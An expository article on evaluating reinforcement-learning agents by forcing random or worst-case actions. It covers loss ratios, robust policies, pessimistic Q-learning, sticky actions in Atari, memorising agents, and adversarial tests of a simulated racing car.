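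The forcing rate $p$ multiplies the whole sum and also influences which states the forced run visits. When $p$ is small, the forced run rarely strays far from the clean one, which is why the earlier approximation works.

### Where the two limits come from

Let $M$ be the largest action gap in a given state with $K$ actions. Forcing the worst action in that state loses $M$, while forcing a random action loses, on average, the mean of the $K$ gaps. The gap for the agent's own choice is zero. If none of the others is negative, the gaps add up to between $M$ and $(K-1)M$, so their mean is between $M/K$ and $(K-1)M/K$. The worst action therefore loses between $K/(K-1)$ and $K$ times as much as a random one. At low forcing rates, both tests sum over nearly the same states, so the ratio of total losses has the same limits.

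Worst actions should do $K/(K-1)$ times as much damage as random ones when all the alternatives are equally bad, only because a random draw sometimes picks the agent's own choice. They should do $K$ times as much when one action is disastrous and the rest are harmless, since a random draw picks the disastrous action only once in $K$ tries on average. The earlier example of the ship under fire falls between these extremes. The damage there is 8 for the worst action and 3.75 on average for a random one, so the ratio is 2.1.

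The upper limit holds only if the agent's choices are the best by true value. Suppose three alternatives have gaps of 6, −2 and −3, so two are better than the agent's choice. The worst action loses 6 and a random one loses 0.25 on average, so the ratio is 24 with just four actions. If enough alternatives are better than the agent's choice, random forcing raises the score and the ratio is no longer meaningful.

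The lower limit holds even if the agent plays badly, because no gap can exceed $M$ under any policy. If the ratio is below $K/(K-1)$ at a very low forcing rate, the tester has therefore either not found the worst actions or run too few episodes to measure the losses accurately.

### A ledge and a corridor

Suppose an agent with four actions can reach a goal along a ledge or through a corridor. It earns 100 minus the number of steps it takes, or nothing if it dies. The ledge is 10 steps long. At every step, one action makes the agent fall to its death and the other three take it forward. The corridor is 14 steps long, and there one action takes the agent a step back and the other three take it forward. The corridor extends behind the starting point, so the agent can always step back.

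At a forcing rate of 5%, the expected returns are:

| | Ledge | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 90 | 86 |
| Return with random actions | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| Return with worst actions | 53.9 | 84.4 |
| Loss from random actions | 10.6 | 0.36 |
| Loss from worst actions | 36.1 | 1.56 |
| Ratio of losses | 3.4 | 4.3 |

On the ledge, a random action is fatal a quarter of the time, so the agent has a 1.25% chance of dying at each step and survives all ten with probability $0.9875^{10}$, or 88%. Under worst actions it survives with probability $0.95^{10}$, or 60%. Multiplying these probabilities by 90 gives the returns in the table. In the corridor, an agent with a chance $q$ of stepping back advances $1-2q$ steps per move on average, so it needs $14/(1-2q)$ moves, which is 14.4 under random actions and 15.6 under worst actions.

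Each route has exactly one harmful move in four, so the low-rate rule predicts a ratio of 4 for both. The exact formula shows why neither ratio is 4. On the ledge, the fatal move has a gap of 90 at every step. But an agent can't be forced again after it dies, and on average it reaches only 8.0 of the ten steps under worst actions, compared with 9.5 under random actions. The loss from worst actions is therefore $0.05 \times 90 \times 8.0$, or about 36, instead of the 45 it would be if the agent always reached all ten steps, as it does in the clean run.

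In the corridor, a step back has a gap of 2, because the agent wastes one move and needs another to regain the lost ground. A longer journey also gives the tester more steps at which to force an action. Worst actions lengthen the journey more than random ones do, which pushes the ratio above $K$ even though the agent's choices are the best available.

The two routes diverge further as the forcing rate rises:

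| Forcing rate | Ratio on the ledge | Ratio in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| 5% | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 16 |

At a rate of 50%, worst actions would send the agent back as often as it moved forward, and the expected number of steps to get through the corridor would be infinite. A real game would have a time limit, so losses in the corridor would eventually level off too.

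A ratio of losses at one forcing rate is therefore a poor summary of how much the two tests differ. A tester can instead compare the forcing rates that cause the same loss. On both routes, random actions at a rate of 20% do the same damage as worst actions at 5%, because a random draw picks the one harmful move a quarter of the time. That factor of 4 holds at every level of loss. It would vary in a game where several actions do different amounts of harm, but the floor on the score distorts a comparison of rates less than a comparison of losses.

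The ratio also does not measure the size of the losses. The corridor has the higher ratio at every forcing rate in the table, but at 5% the agent loses less than 2 points there even under worst actions.

### Cliff walking

An agent that expects no interference should take the ledge, which yields 90 instead of the corridor's 86. It should switch to the corridor once the forcing rate passes about 1.9% if it expects random actions, or about 0.47% if it expects worst actions.

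A well-known textbook exercise turns on the same choice. Cliff walking, which Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, take from Sutton and Barto's textbook, puts an agent on a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Every move costs 1 point, and stepping into the cliff costs 100 and returns the agent to the start. The exercise compares two learning methods. Q-learning is the method behind deep Q-networks, whose target includes the value of the best next action. Sarsa's target instead uses the next action the agent really takes, which is sometimes a random exploratory one:

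$$y_{\text{Sarsa}} = r + \gamma\, Q(s',a').$$

With random exploration on 10% of steps, Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge. Sarsa learns a path further from the cliff, which in the usual layout is at most four moves longer. The shortest path is best for an agent that always takes its chosen action, but Q-learning collects less reward than Sarsa during training because its exploratory moves sometimes send it over the edge. In the usual layout, the cliff is ten squares long, and the shortest path passes through eleven states where one of the four possible moves is a fall. An agent following that path while exploring therefore falls on roughly a quarter of its attempts.

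Sarsa estimates how well the agent will do if it keeps taking random exploratory actions, while Q-learning estimates how well it will do without them. If the exploration rate gradually shrank to zero, Sarsa would move to the edge as well.

A Q-learning agent can have perfectly accurate values and the best possible policy for play without interference, and still lose heavily when a tester forces its actions. A large drop in performance alone is therefore not evidence that the agent has misjudged its situation.

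### The worst step and the worst plan

So far, we have assumed that a harmful move does the same damage whether or not the tester interferes again. In most games the damage depends on later interference, so the worst action to force for one step may not be part of the worst sequence of forced actions.

In a hypothetical example, an agent is walking along a path with a cliff some way off to the side. At one spot, the move the agent would choose and one other are harmless, a third trips it and loses 5 points, and the fourth turns it towards the cliff. If no further moves were forced, the agent would walk straight back, losing 2 points, but while it stands at the edge, one of its four moves would send it over and lose another 2,000.

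By true action value, tripping is the worst move, with a gap of 5 against 2 for turning. But those values leave out any later forced steps. At a forcing rate of 5%, an adversary that turns the agent towards the cliff has a 5% chance of being able to push it over at the next step. The expected costs of forcing the agent at this spot are:

| Rule for the forced action | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Lowest true action value | 5 |
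| Uniform random draw | 8 |
| Best plan for the adversary | 102 |

The planned attack reduces the score by 2 points plus 5% of 2,000, or 102 in total. Under random forcing, turning loses only 27 points, because a second forced action has a one-in-four chance of being the fatal move. Averaging the losses from the four actions (0, 0, 5 and 27) gives about 8. Random actions therefore do more damage here than the worst single action, which loses 5, even though the tester knows every true action value exactly. This is consistent with the lower limit on the ratio of worst-action to random damage, which applies only when forced steps are rare. Below a forcing rate of about 2.6%, the worst single action does more damage than a random one, and at very low rates the ratio approaches 2.9.

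*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* measures how much planning ahead adds to an attack's damage, using simulated robots with continuous actions. The one-step attack adds the small disturbance that lowers the ordinary action value the most. The planned attack instead uses action values that assume the attack will continue at every later step. A standard agent controlling a four-legged robot averaged 5,548 points undisturbed and 5,447 under random disturbances of the same maximum size. The one-step attack reduced its score to 3,435 and the planned attack to 719. Planning added much less damage against another standard agent, controlling a one-legged hopping robot. That agent averaged 3,180 points undisturbed, 1,551 under the one-step attack and 1,473 under the planned one.

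These attacks disturbed every step, and assuming no further interference is most mistaken in that setting. Continuous actions also have no $K$, so the limits on the ratio don't apply. The ratio can't be measured well for the four-legged robot, because its loss from random disturbances was only about 100 points, while the standard error of its undisturbed score was 815.

### Finding the worst plan

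If the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary doesn't need to search every sequence of forced actions. That search would be hopeless in a long game, since 16 steps already give four billion sequences, as counted earlier. To the adversary, the agent is part of the environment. The adversary sees a state, picks an action that takes effect with probability $p$, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. This is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

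Let $W(s)$ be the return the agent can expect from state $s$ under the most harmful adversary. It satisfies

$$W(s) = (1-p)\,Q_W(s,\pi(s)) + p \min_b Q_W(s,b),$$

$$Q_W(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s').$$

*Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this recursion for episodes of fixed length. A computer can solve that version by working backwards from the last step. For a small game without a fixed length, the computer can start from any guess for $W$ and apply the equations repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

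An adversary facing a fixed policy therefore has a best plan that picks one fixed action in each state. It gains nothing from acting unpredictably or remembering what it did earlier. This assumes that a coin toss decides which steps the adversary controls. If it could instead choose when to use a fixed number of forced steps, the state would have to include the number remaining.

Policy iteration, a standard way to solve a decision process like this one, starts with any plan, works out the value of each action if that plan continues, and then switches to the best action in each state. The new plan is never worse than the old one. True action values are the values when the adversary never interferes, so forcing the action with the lowest true value is one round of policy iteration for the adversary, starting from no interference. It therefore does at least as much harm as leaving the agent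 alone, but it may do less harm than random forcing.

A tester can get the second guarantee by leaving random forcing on during the rollouts that compare actions, then forcing the action with the lowest average return. If the averages are accurate, this test does at least as much harm as random forcing at the same rate. At the spot near the cliff, the tester would estimate from these rollouts that turning lowers the return by 27 and tripping lowers it by 5, and would correctly turn the agent towards the edge.

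Solving the whole process is much harder in a game with too many states to list. The tester then has to train an adversary, as Pan and colleagues did for their simulated racing car. According to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, training the adversary can take more experience than training the original agent.

### The best policy against a worst-case adversary

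An ideal worst-action test finds the most harmful adversary for one particular agent. It doesn't show how well a different agent could have done under the same interference. To answer that, Tessler and colleagues define the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process, in which an adversary controls each step with probability $p$. The value of a policy is its return against the adversary that harms it most, and the robust policy is the one with the highest such value:

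$$\pi^*_p \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu} J_\pi(p,\nu).$$

This looks like a game between two players, and in many such games a player must be unpredictable. Anyone who always plays rock will lose to paper. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent here never needs to randomise. The reason is that the two players' actions never combine, since the coin toss hands each step to one of them. The optimal value splits into two separate terms:

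$$V^*_p(s) = (1-p)\max_a Q^*_p(s,a) + p \min_b Q^*_p(s,b).$$

The agent maximises its term whatever the adversary does at that step, and the adversary minimises the other term. The order in which they commit to their policies doesn't matter either.

The result depends on replacing the action. Tessler and colleagues also study a version in which the environment receives a blend of the two actions, $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, and show that the best policy may then have to be random. For example, suppose the agent and the adversary each pick a number from −1 to 1, the environment receives the average, and the reward is its distance from zero. An agent that always picks 1 gets no reward, because the adversary picks −1. If the agent picks 1 or −1 by a coin toss that the adversary can't see, it gets an average reward of 0.5 whatever the adversary picks.

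Forcing actions by a known rule turns one game into another, with the mixed transition probabilities given earlier. Allowing every possible adversary gives a set of games, one for each rule $\nu$, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the robust policy is the best one for the worst game in that set. Planning for uncertain dynamics usually requires a designer to specify ranges for friction coefficients, masses and so on, but here the designer specifies only $p$. However, the set contains only games that the agent's own actions could produce. Forced button presses can't make gravity stronger in a game that has no button for it, so a worst-action test is weak evidence of how a policy would handle that kind of change.

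A tester can also compare an agent with the robust policy. Suppose that the ledge and the corridor are the only routes, and that worst actions replace 5% of steps. The highest possible score is then 84.4 points, from taking the corridor. The score of an agent that takes the ledge drops from 90 to 53.9. Of the 36.1 points it loses, 5.6 are unavoidable (90 minus 84.4), and the other 30.5 come from choosing the ledge. Under random actions at the same rate, the agent loses 10.6 points, of which 4.4 are unavoidable and 6.3 come from the choice of route (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

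A performance drop alone doesn't separate these two parts. In a game where every policy is vulnerable, a large drop might come entirely from the environment. Calculating the split requires the robust value, which is practical to compute in small games but can only be roughly estimated in large ones. For neural networks, Tessler and colleagues train the agent and the adversary in alternation, and they call the method a heuristic because their convergence proof assumes exact calculations.

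### Learning to expect interference

An agent can prepare for worst actions without training against an adversary. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes an early method, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which Gaskett proposed in 2003. This method replaces the value of the best next action in the Q-learning target with a weighted average of the values of the best and worst next actions, with weight $\beta$ on the worst.

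Klima and colleagues later developed a more general family of methods that includes a close equivalent of the pessimistic method. Their work allows a comparison between the pessimistic method and the two learning methods from cliff walking. The table uses Expected Sarsa, a variant of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions instead of using the one the agent took.

| Method | Value given to the next state | Interference it allows for |
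|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_a Q$ | None |
| Expected Sarsa, exploring at rate $\epsilon$ | $(1-\epsilon)\max_a Q + \epsilon\,\text{mean}_a Q$ | Random actions at rate $\epsilon$ |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | $(1-\beta)\max_a Q + \beta\min_a Q$ | Worst actions at rate $\beta$ |

The pessimistic value has the same form as the two-term equation for the robust policy. Klima and colleagues prove that, in games small enough for every value to be stored in a table, this kind of learning converges to the robust values for any fixed attack probability. The agent never has to experience an attack, because it computes what an attacker would do from its own estimates. It therefore needs good estimates for bad actions. A tabular agent gets these by trying every action often enough, but neural networks tend to lack them.

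Klima and colleagues tested trained agents at attack probabilities from 0.1% to 20% per step. On the cliff, the pessimistic agents did about as well as Sarsa and Expected Sarsa in parts of this range, which Klima and colleagues attribute to the grid's small number of safe routes. In a larger world, where two agents jointly steered one robot around puddles, pessimistic Q-learning did best at every attack probability. Even when it allowed for attacks on only 0.1% of steps, it chose a path as short as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. An agent can therefore gain some protection without performing worse when there are no attacks, if several routes are equally good in that case.

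The attack rate assumed in training doesn't have to be exact either. Klima and colleagues trained agents for attacks on 10% of steps and tested them at other rates, and these agents still beat the standard methods in most cases.

But too much pessimism is harmful. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested the method on a cliff world with random elements. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it was as pessimistic as an older method that prepares for the worst possible outcome of every action, although its agent did sometimes reach the goal. The corridor suggests why. If worst actions replace half of all steps, an agent makes no progress on average even where nothing can kill it, so no route looks good to an agent that expects this much interference.

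Liu and colleagues ask how much experience an agent needs to learn a robust policy. Their algorithm simulates forced steps during training and keeps two sets of estimates. Optimistic ones guide the agent's choices, and pessimistic ones guide the adversary's. The distance between them gives an upper bound on how far the current policy could be from the best one. For a game with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the number of episodes needed to get within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value grows as

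$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many episodes. No algorithm can improve on this growth rate even for ordinary reinforcement learning, which is the case $p=0$. Preparing for worst actions is thus not fundamentally harder than learning to play without interference, at least when the agent can list all the states. An Atari agent can't, because it would have to count every possible screen.

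The robust policy may still score less in clean runs, just as the corridor scores 4 points less than the ledge. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained simulated robots with an adversary that blended its actions into the agent's. Giving the adversary a weight of 20% considerably lowered some robots' scores in clean runs, while a weight of 1% left them about the same. But in most of the environments tested, agents trained with the stronger adversary coped better when properties such as the robot's mass changed.

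## What have random-action tests shown about trained agents?

Random-action tests are good at exposing agents that replay a memorised sequence of moves, but much worse at exposing agents that have memorised how to respond to particular screens. Most of the noise used in Atari research also disrupts play less than uniformly random actions would, so a small drop in score under that noise is weak evidence that an agent copes with mistakes in general.

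### A program that plays from memory

In a deterministic game, a program can score well without learning to play. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every sequence of actions and screens it has tried, replays the best sequence so far, and occasionally tries a random action to find a better one. It needs to visit each branch only once, because the same actions always lead to the same result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

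To defeat such programs, Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions. At each step, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action instead. They ran the Brute and a deep Q-network (DQN) for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes:

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
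|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With a minimum score of 0, the Brute's performance drop is 0.96 on *Asterix* and 0.62 on *Beam Rider*, compared with 0.11 and 0.03 for DQN. On *Asterix*, the Brute scores higher than DQN without sticky actions but lower with them. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. This slightly understates the effect on a third method they tested, a simpler learner with hand-designed features, which lost 18% of its score on *Asterix* and 19% on *Space Invaders*.

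The Brute fails because it can no longer reproduce its best game. If a good sequence requires 20 changes of action, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. After the first late change, the game's history is probably one the program has never recorded.

The noise in this experiment was on during training as well, so strictly it was not a forced-action test as defined earlier. The Brute scored its 308 points on *Asterix* after searching a sticky game for 50 million frames, so that score does not measure the effect of adding noise to its 6,909-point sequence. The DQN agents also had time to adapt. Hausknecht and Stone's earlier experiments came closer to a true test because they varied the noise at evaluation. Besides the memorising agent, whose scores collapsed, they tested one trained with some randomness, which scored worse than the memorising agent in a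 deterministic game but held up better under random and repeated actions.

*Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search program for the game *Frogger* that copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five actions. The program's developers learned only afterwards that this technique was already known as the Brute. It scaled badly. Getting from a score of 8 to 9 took at least 1,320 more simulated steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a score of 10 ran out of memory.

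### Repeating an action is not randomising it

A stickiness of 0.25 can be milder than a forcing rate of 1%. Repeating the previous action changes nothing if the agent would have chosen it again, and otherwise it usually causes only a short delay.

Atari agents commonly choose an action once every four frames, and the game draws for stickiness at every frame until the new action gets through. The new action is late by one frame or more with probability 0.25, by two or more with probability $0.25^2$, and so on. The average delay is therefore

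$$0.25 + 0.25^2 + 0.25^3 + 0.25^4 \approx 0.33 \text{ frames},$$

or about 8% of the time the action was meant to last. Only once in 256 decisions does the new action fail to take effect at all. A uniformly random action, by contrast, usually replaces the agent's choice for all four frames.

The repeated action is also one the agent chose a moment earlier in a similar situation, whereas a random action has no connection to the state. Machado and colleagues illustrate the difference with *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by jumping off. Under sticky actions, an agent can protect itself by choosing to do nothing just before it lands on an edge, because its last hop is then unlikely to be repeated. A random draw can select the fatal hop whatever the agent did before, so the only protection is to stay away from edges.

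Machado and colleagues intended sticky actions to be mild, and one of their design criteria was that the noise should not hurt methods that don't rely on determinism. DQN's small losses therefore show that the noise works as intended, but they are little evidence of how DQN would cope with random actions. The *Phoenix* agent described at the start lost 41% of its score when forced to act randomly on 1% of steps. The comparison is loose because the games, agents and training all differ, but the gap is large.

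Papers sometimes confuse repeating the previous action with taking a random one. In *STORI*, a benchmark of Atari games with added randomness, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) describe sticky actions as repeating the previous action. But their formula replaces the agent's action with a draw from a fixed distribution, regardless of the previous action. A reader comparing two "sticky" results should check which rule the software applied.

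Many published Atari scores come from runs that include truly random actions, but at very low rates. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) lists an evaluation rate of 0.1% for C51, Rainbow and IQN, three well-known successors to DQN. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses the same rate on top of sticky actions, so its longest episodes, which last 27,000 steps, contain about 27 random draws. These scores don't show how much the random actions reduce performance, because there are no runs without them for comparison.

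Random actions might even raise an agent's score. Machado and colleagues note that Atari agents tend to score higher with a little randomness than when they always take the action they rate best. This is likely because a deterministic agent can get stuck repeating a useless cycle of moves until a random action breaks it.

### Memorising that survives the noise

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) showed that sticky actions fail to detect a kind of memorising different from the Brute's. Agents moved through small mazes, collecting two objects worth 1 point each, avoiding two worth −1 point each, and finishing at a key worth 0.1. The best possible score was 2.1, and an agent that hadn't finished after 200 steps lost a point. The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes, and the researchers then tested them on mazes they had never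 seen.

In the simplest mazes, the best three agents in each setting averaged the following scores. These agents used convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

| Training mazes | Score on training mazes | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All four groups played their training mazes perfectly, but the first had learned almost nothing that worked in other mazes. Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions to the training mazes to see whether the noise would reveal this, but it did not. The agents with 10 training mazes still scored high, and their results at different levels of stickiness were almost identical to those of agents with 10,000.

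Even a stickiness of 0.99 made little difference when the game repeated the action the agent had *proposed* one step earlier. The agent was in effect playing with a one-step delay, and the action it chose one step earlier is usually still a good one, so this version of the test was too easy to separate the agents. When the game instead repeated the action it had last *executed*, scores fell below zero at high stickiness. At 0.99, only about two of an agent's 200 choices would get through, so every agent failed, however well it had learned.

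Sticky actions did not prevent memorising either. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned rewards and penalties to the objects in each training maze, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, agents averaged 2.0 in training and −0.1 on new mazes. Agents trained with a stickiness of 0.25 still fit these random mazes almost perfectly, although they scored a little higher on new ones.

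These findings differ from the Brute's collapse because the two kinds of agent had memorised different things. The Brute had stored a sequence in which the right move depends on all the moves before it. One unplanned move makes the rest of the sequence useless, so a single forced step can lose almost all of the remaining score. Zhang and colleagues' agents had stored responses to what they saw. A sticky action put them one square off their route, usually in a place they had visited during training, and they walked back. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a "soft" lookup table, one that still works after small disturbances.

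The same point follows from the formula for the loss, which counts only states that the forced run visits. A test on the training mazes therefore doesn't measure what the agent would do in a new maze. A small drop in such a test rules out reliance on an exact sequence, but not memorised levels. A large drop doesn't prove memorisation either, as the cliff-walking example showed.

Changing the starting point tests something different. Machado and colleagues had rejected random starts for Atari, partly because the game stays deterministic after the first moment and programs like the Brute still do well. In the mazes, random starts were a harder test than sticky actions. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent trained on 10 mazes that finished a familiar maze under sticky actions with a nearly perfect score. When it started from a different square of the same maze, it spent all 200 steps stuck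 in a corner. But random starts didn't reveal all memorization. An agent trained on 1,000 mazes with random rewards had learned to navigate from anywhere but still relied on memory to know which objects to collect.

Noise can also make a good agent score poorly. In one episode, a sticky action pushed an agent trained on 10,000 mazes into a penalty object, and it lost a full point. The agent trained on 10 mazes lost only a few hundredths of a point in the same maze. Zhang and colleagues expect such bad luck to affect all agents about equally, so it should average out over many episodes.

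Their tests cover sticky actions and random starts, but not replacing the agent's actions with uniformly random ones. The same reasoning probably applies to random replacements, since one random step in a maze also moves the agent by at most one square. This assumption is less safe in a game where a single random action can put the agent in a state very different from any it saw in training.

Zhang and colleagues recommend testing agents on levels not used in training, even when the environment is already noisy. An agent may need a great many training levels before its training and test scores agree. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a sizeable gap between the two scores in random mazes, even after agents had trained on 20,000 mazes.

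### Sticky actions since 2025

The Brute and maze experiments are now several years old and their agents are outdated, but recent papers still use sticky actions. Examples include Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which tests a tree-search method on 57 Atari games. *Deep Double Q-learning* and *VS-Bench* (2025) both set the stickiness to 0.25. *VS-Bench* has models that read images and text play *Pong*, and many of them failed to score a single point against the game's built-in opponent. MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games for experiments that need less compute, comes with a stickiness of 0.1, according to *β-DQN* (2025).

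Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns longer behaviours, such as climbing down a ladder, and can choose one as a single decision. They tested it on ten games chosen for their difficulty, with five training runs of 200 million frames per game. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player, its interquartile mean was 0.65 and its plain mean 0.54. These scores were higher than those of Rainbow and IQN and about level with those of DreamerV3, a strong agent that learns partly from simulated experience. No agent got a positive score on *Pitfall!*.

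Scores on the full range of games can be much higher. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports an interquartile mean of 4.98 for its best agent and 1.89 for DQN over 56 games. These scores can't be compared with Wayfarer's to judge robustness, because the games differ and neither score measures how far performance drops from a clean run.

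Some papers compare results with and without sticky actions. In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a stickiness of 0.25 lowered every agent's score on MinAtar but left the pattern of results the same. In 2018, Castro and colleagues compared the published settings of DQN, C51, Rainbow and IQN, all without sticky actions, with a common set that included them. The agents' relative performance hardly changed on *Space Invaders*, but on *Seaquest*, C51 was clearly best under the published settings and IQN under the common ones. The common settings also changed the exploration rate and the rule for ending an episode, so sticky actions may not have caused the difference on *Seaquest*.

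Barsainyan and colleagues corrupted the actions of two recent agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, both of which learn a model of the game and train inside it. The agents trained and played under the same noise in four games, with three seeds and 100 test episodes each. Performance fell far more in *Breakout* than in *Boxing*. The researchers point out that *Breakout* has only four actions, and a wrong move left or right can lose the ball at once. *Boxing* has eighteen actions, many of which do similar things, and a boxer who makes a bad move can back away and recover. The same noise level therefore changed less of what happened in *Boxing*, and each change did less harm.

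That contrast reflects differences between the games more than between the agents. Ranking the agents from these runs would be risky because scores can vary widely. In *Breakout* without added noise, DreamerV3 averaged 61 points with a spread of 42.

### Robots trained for the worst and tested at random

In a test closer to the definition used here, Tessler and colleagues replaced a trained policy's actions with random ones at increasing probabilities. Their agents controlled robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo and had trained against an adversary that either replaced their actions with probability $\alpha$ or blended its own into them. The baseline was DDPG, a standard method for continuous actions, trained without an adversary.

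They first tuned the training on Hopper, a one-legged robot, trying values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2. For each setting, they trained five agents from different seeds and ran the final policies for 100 episodes on robots with altered masses and no adversary. The replacement version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. They chose 0.1, with ten updates to the agent for every update to the adversary, and used these settings for the other robots.

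In most of the tasks, both adversarially trained agents beat the baseline under random actions. Replacement worked better than blending on Hopper, but not on every task. Tessler and colleagues plot the results for each task without tabulating them, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

The adversarially trained agents also tended to outperform the baseline when there was no noise. Caution alone can't explain this, because an agent that had only learned to take safer routes, like the corridor in the earlier example, would gain nothing in runs without noise. The result suggests that the adversary also improved learning. On Hopper, its interruptions seem to have served as exploration, since the replacement version beat the baseline even without any other exploration noise.

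Tessler and colleagues tried to separate these effects by letting the agent gather its experience without interruptions while still learning from the robust objective. In the replacement version, the agent improved only when it trained with both the interruptions and the robust objective. A higher score under random actions therefore doesn't prove greater tolerance to them, because part of the lead may have existed before any actions were forced.

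The exception was InvertedPendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright and the agent trained with replaced actions did worse than the baseline. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper didn't suit the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole. The second explanation resembles the harm that too much pessimism does on the cliff. It also fits a related experiment, in which performance fell when they reversed the training ratio to favour the adversary, although in theory the order of the two players' moves should make no difference. However, the agent also received fewer updates in that run, which could explain the fall on its own.

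## How far apart are the results when the same agents face both tests?

The gap between the two tests ranges from nothing to most of an agent's score, depending largely on how the agent was trained. An agent that does well against a competent adversary should do at least as well under random forcing at the same rate, because the adversary could have chosen to act at random. The reverse doesn't hold, since several published agents lose almost nothing to random disturbances but most of their score to ones chosen by an adversary.

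### A racing car with one forced action in eleven

Pan and colleagues tested the same six agents without forced actions, with random forced actions, and with forced actions chosen by a trained adversary. Each agent drove a car round a speedway in TORCS, a racing simulator. It had nine possible actions, each combining steering left, right or straight ahead with accelerating, coasting or braking. One forced action followed every ten of the agent's own. At each step the agent earned a small reward for speed along the road, minus a deduction for moving sideways or away from the centre. It received a penalty of 2.5 points whenever the car was stuck or damaged.

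One agent was a plain DQN. The other five were ensembles that, like the adversary, had ten value estimates for each action. One ensemble trained without forcing, two trained with random forced actions, and two trained against the adversary. One agent in each pair was also risk-averse. During training, it avoided uncertain actions by subtracting from each action's value the variance term that the adversary added. Forcing began only after 550,000 training steps, because an agent that faced the adversary too early couldn't earn any reward.

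The table gives the average penalty score per episode, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Agent | Clean | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, trained on random forcing | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, trained against the adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Risk-averse, trained on random forcing | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
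| Risk-averse, trained against the adversary | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Three of these agents score almost the same in clean runs, at −0.08, −0.09 and −0.10. Against the adversary they score −0.1, −2.0 and −2.1. Each penalty is 2.5 points, so the best of them is penalised about once in 25 episodes and the other two about eight times in 10 episodes.

The risk-averse agent trained on random forcing passes the random test, losing only 0.31 points, but fails the adversarial test, losing 1.91. The random test alone would rank it slightly above the ordinary ensemble trained against the adversary, even though that ensemble takes half as many penalties as it does when the adversary is present. No agent in the table passes the adversarial test and fails the random one. The adversary does between 1.5 and 8 times as much damage as random actions to every agent except the last, whose losses are too small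 to compare after rounding. These ratios are within the theoretical range of 1.1 to 9 for nine actions at low forcing rates.

The table also shows that the drop in score alone can mislead. Training on random forcing improved the ordinary ensemble's score in all three conditions, but its clean score improved much more than its score under random actions. Its loss from random actions therefore grew from 0.2 points to 0.9, which makes the agent look more fragile under random forcing even though it scored better there than before.

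Pan and colleagues attribute the adversary's advantage to the number of deliberate moves needed to cause a crash. In one example, the adversary kept steering a plain DQN to the right until it hit the wall, while random actions barely changed the car's course. Three of the nine actions steer right, so five random forced steps have only a 1 in 243 chance of all steering right. The agent also takes forty actions of its own between the first and last of those steps, which gives it plenty of time to correct its course.

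This account fits the ensemble that trained without forcing, which lost 0.2 points under random actions and 1.6 under the adversary. It fits the plain DQN less well, because that agent lost 2.2 points under random actions, more than two thirds of its loss under the adversary. Many of its crashes therefore did not require a planned attack.

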